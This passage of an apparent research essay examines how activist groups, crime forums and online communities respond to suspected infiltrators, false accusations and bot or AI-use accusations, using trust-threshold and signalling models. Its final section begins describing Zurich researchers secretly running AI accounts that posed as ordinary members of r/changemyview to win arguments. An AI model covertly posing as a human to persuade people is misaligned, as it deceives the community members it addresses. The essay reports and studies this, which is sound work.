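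These groups assumed that police were present and carried on. Meetings opened with a request that any officer in the room identify himself, and members hissed and booed in reply. When Collective Action Now obtained a security dossier about itself just before a protest, the chair of its meeting ended the discussion by saying, "The only difference this time is that we saw the dossier." ACT UP once identified an infiltrator but let him stay and planned around him, because members preferred a known agent to an unknown one.

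Thomas-Hébert argues that the groups' nonviolent identity protected them because an agent provocateur who proposed violence would stand out. Open meetings made it easy to recruit, and there was little to betray. One veteran asked, "If they know everything we're doing, what do they know?" Members did keep some secrets, planning arrests in small meetings and leaving the details out of the minutes.

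The contrast between the cities is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers' methods of choosing interviewees favoured the conclusions they reached. Arslanalp and Betancor Nuez looked for people affected by repression and lawyers who defend them. Thomas-Hébert studied veterans who had stayed active, and acknowledges that this left out people whom surveillance had driven away.

In Madrid, the effects of infiltration are also hard to separate from those of fines. A 2015 law lets the authorities fine people €600 for disrespecting the police and up to €600,000 for an unauthorised protest near critical infrastructure, and notice of a fine can arrive weeks later. Activists who said their groups had cut back on civil disobedience mostly blamed the cost of the fines. All the testimony about infiltration that Arslanalp and Betancor Nuez quote comes from two of their 17 interviewees. It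 is good evidence that some groups became more closed, but not that infiltration made them give up civil disobedience.

Two more cases, one in Cardiff and one in St Paul, Minnesota, help to test why some groups carried on. Inquest's *Surveil and Conquer* describes the St Paul group, which helped protesters prepare for the 2008 Republican convention. The group ran a public website and published a comic video in which a masked anarchist throws a petrol bomb that lights a barbecue. Police sent in undercover officers, recruited informers and cited the petrol bomb to justify raids. Prosecutors charged eight members with conspiracy under a state anti-terrorism law.

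| Group | Open to strangers? | Legal risk | How close were the agents? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, from 2005 | Yes | Some arrests | A friend and one member's partner | Collapsed before exposure |
| St Paul, 2007–2010 | Public website and video | Terrorism-related charges | Officers and informers inside the group | Solidarity broke down after one defendant pleaded guilty |
| Madrid, 2020–2025 | Less and less | Large, unpredictable fines | Friends for years, and one member's partner | Closed ranks, with some new alliances |
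| New York, 2016–2019 | Yes | Arrests that members had planned for | Mostly people at public meetings | Carried on |

Openness alone does not explain the difference, because the Cardiff group was as welcoming as the New York one, and the St Paul group had advertised itself. Openness leaves an agent less to find out, but "Marco Jacobs" did his damage by setting people against each other, which required no secrets. A commitment to nonviolence would not have stopped him either, because he discouraged direct action. Such a commitment helps against a provocateur but does little against an agent who is pleasant and moderate.

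Legal risk explains more of the New York activists' attitude. They knew roughly what would happen if police arrested them, and a 1985 court settlement restricts police spying on political groups there, although the police have broken it. The groups were also mostly white and middle-class, and Thomas-Hébert doubts that Black-led movements could safely take the same attitude. At a protest after police killed Stephon Clark, a Black man, one organiser accepted water only from people she knew. Police had infiltrated the city's Black Lives Matter marches only a few years earlier, but a white-led group might have called her caution paranoia.

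Close ties probably matter at least as much. The New York activists describe agents as strangers they spotted, or thought they spotted, at meetings. None describes a longtime friend who turned out to be an officer. Their groups survived knowing that police attended meetings, which is easier to bear than learning that someone close to them was an officer. The study therefore cannot show that a nonviolent identity would have protected people like Kennedy's friends.

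The New York findings may be out of date, because activists who could laugh about police at their meetings in 2018 may find it harder now. Novara Media's *US Immigration Agents Caught Spying on Leftwing Activists* (2026) reports that Homeland Security agents spied on labour unions, a climate group and socialist organisations this year. One of the two operations began in January, four days after immigration agents shot dead a nurse, Alex Pretti, during protests in Minneapolis.

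All these groups met in person, even if they also used email and social media, so their experience is only a partial guide to online communities. Members of a forum who have never met have less to lose than Kennedy's friends did, so their doubts about the past would probably be milder. They also have fewer ways to recover, since activists rebuilt trust partly through listening sessions and long-standing friendships outside the group. Police could not fill a movement with agents, because each agent was a real person, either an officer living a false life or a recruited informer. An online group cannot assume that agents are few, and it learns much less about a newcomer from 50 posts than activists learn from working beside someone for a year.

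## How often do suspicious communities accuse the wrong people?

An online group that knows little about its newcomers must judge them by weak signs that genuine members also show, such as an odd posting schedule or questions that seem too curious. How many of the accused are innocent depends on how reliable these signs are and what share of members are agents. Members usually don't know either of these after agents are exposed.

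### Why a good test still accuses mostly members

Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to covert agents. The members devise a test that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of genuine members. It flags 90 agents and 495 of the 9,900 genuine members, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts belong to agents. That share would be much higher if agents were more common.

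| Agents among 10,000 accounts | Agents flagged | Members wrongly flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |

If *b* is the share of accounts that are agents, *c* the share of agents that the test catches and *f* the share of genuine members it wrongly flags, the share of flagged accounts that are agents is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With this test, an accusation is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 5% of accounts are agents.

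A community that has just discovered a few agents has reason to suspect that there are more. But five agents among 10,000 accounts are only 0.05%, and this test would accuse more members than agents unless there were about a hundred times as many agents. The shock of an exposure can easily make people overestimate the share of agents and place their community in the bottom row of the table when it belongs in one of the top two.

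Failing the test still raises the chance that an account is an agent from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to look more closely. If the members then used a second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 81 agents and about 25 members would fail both, so 77% of those accounts would be agents. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since writing that seems mechanical to one moderator will probably seem so to the next. Expelling everyone who failed the first test would remove nine agents in ten but also one genuine member in twenty, a loss that a drug ring might accept but a gardening forum should not.

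The members could estimate what share of accounts are agents from the number the test flags. With no agents, it would flag 5% of accounts. It flags 5.85%, which implies that 1% are agents. But if the test flags only 4% of genuine members, the same count implies 2.2%. So the members need to know exactly how often the test flags genuine members, and they would have to try it on people they are sure are genuine to find out.

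Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI judge whether images and videos are real or AI-generated. In some posts, the person who submits the image or video already knows the answer, and a bot publishes it 12 hours later. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) compared the group's verdict with the answer in 285 such posts. The group was right 72% of the time. It missed 24 of the 119 AI posts and called 55 of the 166 real ones AI.

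The group caught 80% of the fake pictures and wrongly flagged 33% of the real ones. In the forum with 100 agents, a test with those rates would flag about 80 agents and 3,280 genuine members, so 98% of the accusations would be wrong. The comparison is rough, because judging a picture is different from judging a member, and people who want to fool a forum choose real pictures that look fake. The group would probably make fewer mistakes with ordinary pictures, but it would need to make far fewer to be safe in a community where agents are rare.

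Over the year, the odds that the group would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month. The group also seems to have missed fewer AI posts, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. Members had become more willing to say "AI" without getting better at telling the difference. Exposure could have the same effect on any community, which would then catch more agents but also wrongly accuse more members.

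Small groups were the least accurate. On the 20 posts where three people gave reasoned verdicts, the majority was right only 45% of the time, and in nine of its eleven mistakes it called a real post AI. When four or more people gave verdicts, the majority was right 85% of the time, though there were only 27 such posts. Most commenters relied on how the picture looked, and only 4% tried to trace where it came from. Elmas thinks that one person who found the source could settle a whole thread. The nearest equivalent for a suspected member is someone who has met him, but people who met Mark Kennedy were wrong about him for seven years.

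### The FBI's false accusations

Members of r/RealOrAI make honest mistakes, but some people want a community to accuse the wrong person. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran a series of covert programmes, known together as COINTELPRO, against the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations, the student left and others. The US Senate Select Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counts 2,370 separate actions that the FBI approved. (The committee is better known as the Church Committee, after its chairman.)

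All of the programmes falsely labelled real members as informers, a tactic agents called the "snitch jacket" and activists now call snitch-jacketing. The FBI sent anonymous letters, made phone calls and faked informers' reports. Sometimes it had a real informer start the rumour, so a person who warned a group about a spy could be an informer themselves.

One target in San Diego advised young men about the military draft. By coincidence, he had been present when federal agents arrested one draft offender, and had visited the place where another was staying shortly before that man's arrest. An FBI informer remarked at a meeting that this was "strange", and according to the local FBI office everyone in the adviser's circle then ostracised him. The informer did not need to invent anything, because in a small movement whose members keep meeting each other, somebody will often have been near two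 arrests by chance.

In another case, police in Los Angeles arrested five Black Panthers and released four. The FBI authorised a rumour that the fifth, a local leader, was still in custody because he had made a deal. The same rumour would have sounded at least as convincing if police had released him first. When people would take either outcome as a sign of informing, neither is evidence of it, but the suspicion can still ruin someone.

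Marx describes how the FBI framed William Albertson, a Communist for almost thirty years, as an informer. It planted forged documents on him, including a letter that offered information in return for a "raise in expenses". The party expelled him, his friends shunned him, he could not find work and somebody burned his home. The FBI later asked him to become an informer, and he refused. In a memo, the FBI boasted that the affair had discouraged many dedicated communists from taking part and that the party was still in turmoil.

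The FBI also tried to raise members' estimates of the base rate. Fourteen of its offices once interviewed contacts of the Revolutionary Union at the same time to make them think informers had reached the group's leadership. A directive that Marx quotes recommended more interviews with the New Left to "enhance the paranoia" and persuade people that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The FBI was trying to convince members that they were in the bottom row of the table. Someone who believes that will treat a weak sign as near proof.

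Most of what is known about the effects comes from reports FBI officers sent to their own headquarters, and those officers had reason to claim success. In *There's Something Happening Here* (2004), the sociologist David Cunningham found that false accusations worked better against the Klan than against the New Left. Klan members respected the police and kept their membership half secret, while student groups had learned to expect such tricks.

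The FBI used snitch-jacketing on groups known to have killed informers. George Moore, who ran the FBI's Racial Intelligence Section, told the US Senate Select Committee that, as far as he knew, nobody had died because of it. Asked whether this was luck or planning, he said, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure." Members of these movements did kill people they suspected of informing. In 1969 Black Panthers in Connecticut tortured and shot Alex Rackley, a member they took for an informer, and in 1975 members of the American Indian Movement killed the activist Anna Mae Aquash after rumours that she was one. There is no good evidence that either was an informer. People still dispute whether the FBI had any part in those suspicions, and a group that fears informers can start such rumours on its own.

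Christian Davenport's *How Social Movements Die* (2015) draws on police files and the group's own records to study the Republic of New Africa, which was founded in Detroit in 1968 and wanted an independent Black state in the American South. Davenport argues that police pressure and the group's internal quarrels made each other worse, and that repression did most harm when it took a form that members had not prepared for. Rehearsing for a raid, for example, does not help members decide whether a colleague is an informer. The group did have informers, so much of the suspicion was justified, but the book covers only one organisation and gives no rate of false accusations.

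### Hackers who suspected each other

Anonymous, a loose network of activist hackers, had no membership list and did not meet in person. In June 2011 FBI agents caught Hector Monsegur, a New Yorker known online as Sabu, who led an offshoot called LulzSec. He agreed to cooperate and kept chatting with other hackers for about nine months. On 6 March 2012 American prosecutors announced charges against several of them, and Sabu's role became public.

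At least one person had already guessed that Sabu was an informer. In August 2011 a hacker called Virus told him that disappearing and then coming back with offers of money looked like an FBI tactic. The conversation appeared online, but Sabu denied the accusation and many people went on working with him. Hackers in that scene often called each other informers, so a correct accusation looked much like the false ones. A community that accuses people too freely may harm its members and also ignore accusations that are correct.

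Within a day of learning about Sabu, Anonymous hackers had defaced a security company's website and denounced him as a traitor. Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist who had spent years in the network's chatrooms, describes the shock and mistrust in *Hacker, Hoaxer, Whistleblower, Spy* (2014). Nobody counted how many innocent people came under suspicion. The arrests also removed several of the most skilled members at once, so distrust alone cannot explain Anonymous's later decline.

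In 2025 suspicion fell on whole forums. BreachForums, where criminals traded stolen data, went offline in April, and in June French police arrested several people they suspected of running it. In July police in Kyiv arrested the suspected administrator of XSS, a leading Russian-language crime forum, and authorities seized its main web address. Police confirmed these events.

XSS reappeared on the dark web, and many members said that the police were now running it as a trap. Some of its former moderators left and opened a rival forum. In August a group using the name ShinyHunters, which had ties to BreachForums, said that the police controlled a revived version of that site too. The police did not confirm either claim, but they also said nothing while they were running Hansa, so their silence is little evidence either way. As with Dream Market in 2017, users had no way to find out whether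 the claims were true.

Suspecting a forum is less harmful than suspecting a person. Members who left the XSS forum lost some deposits and a good place to trade if it was genuine, but those who stayed risked prison if it was a trap. Leaving made sense even for someone who thought a trap fairly unlikely. If a community expels a member on the same odds and is wrong, most of the harm falls on him, and his accusers lose very little.

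### "You're a bot"

Accusing somebody on social media takes almost no effort. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) used a language model to search English-language replies posted on Twitter between 2007 and 2022. They found more than nine million accusing another user of being a bot (an automated account).

The meaning of "bot" as an accusation changed around 2017. Before then, accusers used it much like words such as "software" and "script", and the accused had often posted the same thing repeatedly. Afterwards, they used it more like "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and from 2018 also like "russian". Thirteen of the twenty largest topics that drew accusations in 2021 were political. The change followed the 2016 American election, when the press began writing a great deal about covert accounts. That coverage was a kind of exposure for a whole platform, and people seem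 to have responded mainly by using "bot" as an insult.

Assenmacher and colleagues tested how often accusers were right by checking 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called a bot. They used Botometer, an Indiana University program that scores accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). More of the accounts looked human than automated. If accusers were good judges, the accounts with the most accusers should have had the highest scores. The correlation between the number of accusers and the score was weak before 2017 (0.23, where 1 is a perfect match) and close to zero from 2017 onwards (0.08).

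Most accounts that people privately checked on Botometer did not score as likely bots, even though people might judge better when they are not trying to win an argument. Botometer's website let anyone check an account without its owner finding out. Elmas (2026), who also studied r/RealOrAI, analysed these checks in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* With bulk queries by researchers and programs removed, the data covered 1.18 million checks of about 835,000 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. Only 16.5% of the accounts scored 0.8 or more, the usual sign of a bot, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less.

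Suspicion was a better sign when many people shared it. At least five people checked the same account on the same day in the case of 801 accounts. Of these accounts, 28% looked like bots, and the platform had suspended 22% by August 2026, compared with an estimated 13% of checked accounts in general. But crowds also checked some unlikely accounts. The largest crowd, 217 people in a day, checked Elon Musk, and 36 people once checked an academic whose score was 0.11. Among the accounts that crowds checked, those mostly replying to others, often in long arguments, tended to have some of the lowest scores.

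These results differ only slightly from those of Assenmacher and colleagues, though they seem to contradict them. Across all the accounts in the Botometer records, the correlation between the number of checks and the score was only 0.05, partly because people checked 85% of the accounts just once. The score was clearly higher only for accounts that were checked repeatedly, with a median of 0.34 for accounts checked once and 0.62 for the 530 checked fifty times or more. Accusations from two or three people are therefore very weak evidence that an account is a bot, and even fifty accusations leave a lot of doubt.

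Botometer makes mistakes, so none of these figures is a true error rate. Checking an account is also weaker than accusing it, since some people were only curious and others were looking up themselves or a friend. The records end before cheap language models could run large numbers of convincing accounts. Bots may be more common now, which would make the same level of suspicion right more often. But when users told Botometer why they thought an account was a bot, they most often cited its posting behaviour (31% of explanations), such as repetition or the rate of posting. A well-made AI account can avoid both of these signs.

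Accounts that people had checked were somewhat more likely to disappear from a sample of public tweets than accounts nobody had checked yet (17.1% vs. 14.3%). The checks were private and the owners didn't know about them, so they can't have driven the owners away. Some owners may have faced public accusations at the same time, and the platform suspended other accounts. There is still little research on how genuine people react to being called bots.

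### Accused of using AI

Writers, students and artists are now accused of something related, which is having a machine do their work. The accusation concerns how they made something, not who they are, but like the seller whom PsychForum expelled, they have to prove that something did not happen.

Accusers seem to overrate their judgement. Most survey respondents in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) were confident that they could tell AI text from human text, but interviewees often struggled to. "AI" may also be turning into a general insult, as "bot" did. In 38 online book reviews whose writers suspected AI, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) counted seven complaints about wasted money or time, and seven about "fluff", "filler" or "slop". Readers who feel cheated by a bad book may find AI a plausible explanation.

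False accusations probably affect some groups more than others. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites evidence that they have disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors, as well as new authors without a recognisable style. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes false accusations against an autistic professor and an autistic student, who attributed hers to her "formulaic" writing. It also cites two neurodivergent writers who tested their own work with several AI detectors and got far more false alarms than the makers advertise. These are mostly individual reports, but they suggest that a second test often fails to clear innocent people because those whose writing differs from the average may fail every test that looks for such differences.

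Students often complain that they have been falsely accused of cheating. In a collection of Reddit posts about AI in education, *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 such complaints and 33 posts by students who had cheated and been caught. We can't work out the share of accusations that are false from these counts, because innocent students have more reason to post than guilty ones, and some of the 108 may have been lying.

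Chinese communities where buyers commission drawings and pay for human work have invented a trial for artists accused of using AI, called the *AI duidu*, or AI bet. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries. Both sides often deposit money with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, usually for about two hours, on a subject the accuser may reveal only after the stream starts. Afterwards, established artists and experienced buyers vote on whether the disputed picture was AI-made.

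A drawing test is much more demanding than inspecting a finished picture, because an artist who cannot draw will find it hard to hide. But it cannot show whether she used AI for a particular picture. A skilled artist who used AI could pass, and a nervous one who did not could fail. Artists who decline the test look guilty, although one accuser admitted that "there are plenty of socially anxious artists". Other attempts to clear one's name can also backfire. Accusers dismissed one artist's video of his drawing process because it started from finished lines without a draft.

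The procedure was often unfair. Some organisers changed the rules the day before a stream or during it, and an artist who lost learned only afterwards that finishing the drawing by hand was not enough to win. The people running one stream muted viewers who disagreed. One accused artist reported online abuse to the police.

The accuser won every bet that the 17 interviewees had joined and that reached a verdict. In one, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI. If people bet only after seeing several strong signs of AI use, most of the accused may well be guilty. But only three of the interviewees were accused artists, and artists who cleared their names may have been less likely to be found or to agree to an interview. In most cases nobody knows for certain how the disputed picture was made, so the community can't learn how often its votes are wrong.

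## When does the risk of an infiltrator stop people dealing with strangers?

People who cannot tell which strangers are agents can still decide whether to deal with strangers at all. The sociologist Coleman proposed in 1990 that people facing such a decision should trust somebody if they expect to gain more than they lose. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) explains this rule and its weaknesses.

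### The threshold

Suppose a buyer gains G from dealing with an honest seller and loses L if the seller is a covert agent, and p is the chance that the seller is one. Dealing pays on average while (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which is the same as saying

p < G/(G + L).

Suppose a buyer values a successful purchase at 10. If buying from an agent means prison, he might value that loss at 1,000, and he should stop once about 1% of sellers are agents. If it means a warning letter, he might value the loss at 5, and he should carry on until about 67% of sellers are agents. Two buyers can therefore read the same news about police on a market and agree on how many agents there are, yet one can sensibly stop buying while the other continues.

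James points out that the rule allows only for trusting a stranger or walking away, when people can also check. Suppose a check lowers the buyer's payoff by 1 and catches nine agents in ten. The buyer facing prison can then accept a p of about 8% instead of 1%. If, instead of checking, he limits what an agent could learn about him, so that L falls from 1,000 to 100, his threshold is 9%. Encrypting an address before sending it is one way to do this, and unlike a check, it carries no risk of a false accusation.

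### Why secrets favour small groups

A sale puts two people at risk, but one agent in a group can betray a secret shared by all its members. If each member independently has a chance p of being an agent, a group of n people contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, a group of 50 has about a 39% chance of containing an agent.

| Chance that any one member is an agent | Group of 5 | Group of 50 | Group of 500 |
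|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | almost 100% |

The fifth member of a group planning a secret protest may be the only one who can drive, while the fifty-first probably adds little but could give away just as much. As the group grows, G falls and L stays the same, so the threshold falls too, and a smaller risk of infiltration is enough to rule out admitting one more person.

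A group that almost certainly has an agent in it already loses little by admitting another, as long as it keeps few secrets. The New York activists who joked about police at their meetings were in this position, and they discussed the details of planned arrests only in small meetings.

The formula assumes that agents are scattered at random, but police choose their targets. If they put one agent into every group they worry about, then for a genuine member of a group of five, the chance that any particular colleague is the agent is one in four, and the group's small size doesn't protect it. LulzSec, for example, was a small group whose leader was the informer.

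### What newcomers pay

Anyone can escape a bad reputation online by returning under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online chat group. The members found out and drove her away. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and later others, and was last heard of claiming to be dying of AIDS.

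In one model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and the victim loses 1, while two cheaters get nothing. Everybody can see each name's past behaviour. If names are permanent, members can keep almost everyone cooperating by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, the punishment fails because a cheater can come back as a newcomer whom everyone treats well.

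The remedy is to treat newcomers just badly enough that members gain nothing by cheating and then starting again. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes cheat them. In a large community where a tenth of the members leave each round and mistakes are rare, their formula implies that established members must cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds. The community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have brought.

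Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where a few people make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than letting established members take advantage of newcomers. Established members have to be better off than newcomers by at least as much as someone could gain by cheating, and taking the difference from newcomers is the least wasteful way to achieve this. In theory, members could trust everyone and agree to stop cooperating for good after the first offence, but then a single mistake would end the community. A group that shuts down at the first sign of an agent has the same weakness, because any agent, or any false rumour of one, can destroy it.

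The proof is about cheats, and it applies poorly to covert agents. A long apprenticeship deters a cheat because he wants a quick profit, but a police officer draws a salary throughout. Friedman and Resnick see a similar difficulty with entry fees. If some members care a hundred times less about money than others, a fee high enough to deter them will keep the poorer ones out. A police force is like a very rich member in this respect, so a community that raises its dues after an exposure will lose genuine people who are short of money or time before it loses agents.

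In an online support group for about 400 parents of critically ill premature babies, a member who said she was a 15-year-old girl called Kim deceived the others for months. When they found out, many parents stopped posting, even though none of them was risking prison. The group agreed that members would give a coordinator proof that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off. The account comes from a 1998 press report quoted by Friedman and Resnick, which gives no figure for how many left.

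The burden on new sellers can grow without anyone deciding to increase it, as it did on PsychForum, the psychedelics forum. Bancroft and colleagues report that a new seller there needed most of a year's trading and many reviews from other markets. That record became harder to earn after big markets closed in 2017. The administrators responded by letting a leading seller vouch for a beginner, provided the leading seller covered any losses the beginner caused.

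Friedman and Resnick propose a name that each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary checks who the person is and certifies the new name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. If the support groups shared one such system, a woman like the one who invented an eating disorder could deceive only one of them. But a covert agent who has never been caught would get a certificate like anyone else. Drug buyers would also have to prove their real identity to the intermediary, which they very much want to avoid.

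### Signals an impostor cannot afford

Signalling theory is about which actions can prove that somebody is genuine. According to *Signalling theory*, a page by the Italian research group LABSS, people should believe only actions that a faker could not take. The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this to criminals in *Codes of the Underworld*. A passage quoted in *Criminal ISO other criminals* explains that dark glasses and thieves' slang prove very little, because anyone can buy the glasses and learn the slang.

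A signal of trustworthiness works only if it costs more than an impostor would gain from being trusted and less than an honest person would. Suppose an honest seller expects to make 50 from years of repeat business, and a cheat could steal 10 once. A nonrefundable deposit of 20 will keep out the cheat but not the honest seller. A deposit does not work against a police officer, because access may be worth more to the police than the business is worth to any seller. Any deposit large enough to deter the police would then deter honest sellers too.

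To screen out agents, a group must therefore require something that an agent cannot do. Gambetta's examples are mostly crimes. In a Boston Globe interview, excerpted in The Society Pages' *The Boston Globe ran a story over the weekend about fascinating research*, he says that some paedophile rings require new members to supply photographs nobody has seen before. Members who do so have incriminated themselves and are unlikely to be undercover agents.

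Shared crimes also discourage betrayal later. One boss in the Camorra, the Naples mafia, made all his men fire at least one shot in every murder, so that each could incriminate the others. Washington Monthly's *how violence is a source of trust* (2013) quotes research in which having discussed violence together predicted cooperation better than kinship did, even in the Camorra clan. That may be partly because men discuss violence only with people they already cooperate with.

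Such tests work better against police officers than against informers, who have often committed the crimes already. Robert Hardy, the FBI's informant in Camden, trained the raiders. Officers can also pass them. Joseph Pistone of the FBI spent six years inside the Bonanno mafia family as "Donnie Brasco", according to an article published by the RCMP, Canada's national police.

Law-abiding groups have no equivalent signal. They can ask for time, personal recommendations or a meeting in person, but a paid agent can provide all of these. Asking for more of them mainly hurts genuine strangers. In Social Science Space's *Social Science Bites*, Gambetta describes New York taxi drivers, including Black drivers, who would not pick up young Black people. An honest passenger had no practical way to prove he was honest.

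Demanding proof can also do harm where most people are honest. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, ran experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland in which one player decided whether to trust a second. Some of the second players stood to gain from a long relationship, and others would have profited more from a single betrayal. In some games, the second player could first spend money to signal an interest in a long relationship. This option did not raise trust overall, and it lowered trust under some conditions. Przepiorka and Diekmann think this is because many players who could have profited from betrayal behaved honestly anyway, so the signal added little information.

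### Does the rule fit what people did?

After the Hansa announcement, about 85% of the Reddit commenters who stated their plans meant to keep buying drugs online. The police had obtained at least 10,000 home addresses from 420,000 users, or about 2.4%. A buyer who expected the same odds on the next market would expect to gain from buying again unless being identified was more than about 41 times as bad as the purchase was good. It probably wasn't that bad for small buyers, since most of those whom police had contacted in Operation Hyperion got only a warning.

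That estimate favors the rule, because many of the 420,000 may never have bought anything. If only a tenth of them had, the risk for a real buyer was about 24%, and under the rule he should have stopped if being identified was more than about three times as bad as the purchase was good. Many people would consider a visit from the police worse than that. The rule fits what the buyers did, but it would also have fitted if half of them had stopped.

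This explanation accounts better for differences between people. Vendors risked years in prison, so we would expect them to react more strongly than buyers, and on Dream Market some vendors seem to have abandoned valuable usernames.

The risk of an infiltrator can also explain why stable pairs kept trading through market closures. If a customer's regular seller is an agent, the police already have his address, so one more order does little extra harm. Buying from a new seller adds a new risk of exposure. If p, the chance that a seller is an agent, is 1%, a buyer who places 20 orders with one seller has a 1% chance of dealing with an agent, while a buyer who spreads them across 20 sellers has an 18% chance of dealing with at least one.

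Przepiorka and Diekmann's threshold also counts the value of future deals. If a buyer expects ten deals worth 10 each with an honest partner, and would lose 1,000 once to an agent, he can accept a 9% chance that his partner is an agent, instead of 1%. But their model assumes that a bad partner does harm at the first opportunity. An agent who waits and collects evidence does more damage the longer the relationship lasts, so years of smooth dealing are good evidence that a partner is not a thief, but much weaker evidence that he is not an agent.

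The advantage of established sellers is harder to interpret, because buyers also use reputation to avoid fraud and bad drugs. Holtkamp and colleagues tried to separate these motives using 10,465 sales on the Silk Road 3.1 market. Good ratings raised prices more for drugs such as heroin than for prescription drugs, which buyers can partly judge from pictures of the tablets and packaging. They found little sign that ratings mattered more for drugs with heavier legal penalties. So buyers seem to have paid more to avoid bad drugs, but not noticeably more to reduce their legal risk.

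A seller's rating is weak evidence of whether he works for the police. Some PsychForum users thought a long career was a warning, because it gave the police more time and more reason to look for the seller. But they would not buy from an unknown seller either, unless a known one vouched for him. A good record can make a seller less likely to be a thief but more likely to be under investigation, and buyers would need estimates of both risks to judge which matters more.

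### Habit, dependence and careless people

People may have kept buying out of habit, without weighing the risk. For example, someone who ordered every month and had never had trouble may simply have ordered again. Habit and weighing the risk lead to the same behaviour when the perceived risk is low, and differ only for people who believe their chance of meeting an agent is above the level at which they would stop. To identify these people, a researcher would have to ask buyers how likely they think they are to meet an agent and how likely it would have to be before they stopped. The studies of Hansa's users did not include these questions.

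Dependence raises the risk worth accepting, because refusing to deal then brings a loss of its own. If that loss is D, the threshold becomes (G + D)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 1,000 and D at 90, a buyer should accept a risk of almost 10% instead of 1%. This could apply to someone addicted to heroin, or to a cocaine importer, who cannot arrange a shipment without talking to anybody. It may be why thousands of Sky ECC customers bought ANOM phones within weeks of learning that police had broken into Sky. Addiction cannot fully explain why buyers take the risk, though. PsychForum allowed only drugs that its administrators considered to have a low risk of addiction, and in late 2017 so many new users arrived that it had to close registration for a time.

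After Hansa, many Reddit users believed that the police catch only careless people. Someone who believes this can accept that agents are common and still think his own risk is close to zero. No number of arrests can change his mind, because he takes each one as evidence that the person arrested made a mistake. Bancroft and colleagues say that predatory criminal forums tend to dismiss people who get caught as careless, while PsychForum's members showed them more sympathy.

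### Where the rule fails

The rule is almost impossible to disprove by watching what people do, because some choice of G, L and p will fit nearly any decision. James makes a related complaint, that Coleman's model does not explain where people's estimate of p comes from. After an exposure, that estimate is the main thing people lack, and a buyer who cannot say whether p is 0.5% or 5% cannot use a threshold of 1% to decide.

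The real p also depends on what the community does. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) analyses impostors in cases as different as teenagers with fake driving licences and Tutsi who pretended to be Hutu to escape the Rwandan genocide, and concludes that the share of impostors depends on how much their targets care about catching them, not on how much the impostors want to succeed. A simple calculation shows why. If a check takes 1 unit of effort and catches 90% of impostors, it is worth making only while p is above 1/(0.9 × L). When p rises above that level, everyone checks and impostors give up, until p falls below it, people stop checking and impostors return. With L at 1,000, p should settle at about 0.1%, but with L at 5 it should settle at about 22%. If so, the communities with most to lose would have the fewest agents. But the argument holds only if impostors suffer when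 they are caught, and an officer who loses a forum account can open another the same afternoon.

*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, also gives direct evidence that people do not follow the rule even when they have the numbers. In its experiments, a person could keep $5 or hand it to an anonymous stranger. Money handed over became $20, and the stranger could return $10 or keep everything. The person stood to gain or lose $5, so under the rule they should trust a stranger who is more likely than not to be honest. When the same bet was a lottery, participants were more cautious than that, and wanted a 62% chance of winning in one study and 75% in another. On average they gave the stranger only a 45% or 59% chance of being honest. By their own answers, only 30% of them should have trusted the stranger, but 64% did in the first study and 56% in the second.

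Participants who trusted a stranger generally gained, since 79% and 90% of the strangers returned the money. Dunning and colleagues argue that people trust partly because they feel they ought to, and that refusing would insult the other person. When both players in a game with the same payoffs chose at the same time, so that neither openly trusted the other, only about a third of participants cooperated.

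The sums were small and the strangers were at worst greedy, so the result may not apply to a drug importer choosing a partner. It probably does apply to hobby forums and activist groups, where asking someone to prove who he is feels rude. Reluctance to ask helps a covert agent. Several members of the Cardiff network suspected "Marco Jacobs" while he was still among them but still went to his farewell dinner.

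## How have communities reacted to covert AI accounts?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million subscribers. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" (∆) to a commenter who changes their mind. The researchers wanted to see how many deltas the AI accounts could earn. The forum's Rule 3 restricts members from accusing each other of bad faith, which keeps debates from turning into quarrels about motives but also makes it awkward to ask whether a stranger is genuine.

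The forum stayed open after members found out, and police arrested nobody. Closures and arrests make Hansa and EncroChat hard to interpret, so this should have been the easiest case in which to measure the effect of exposure alone.

### How the experiment worked

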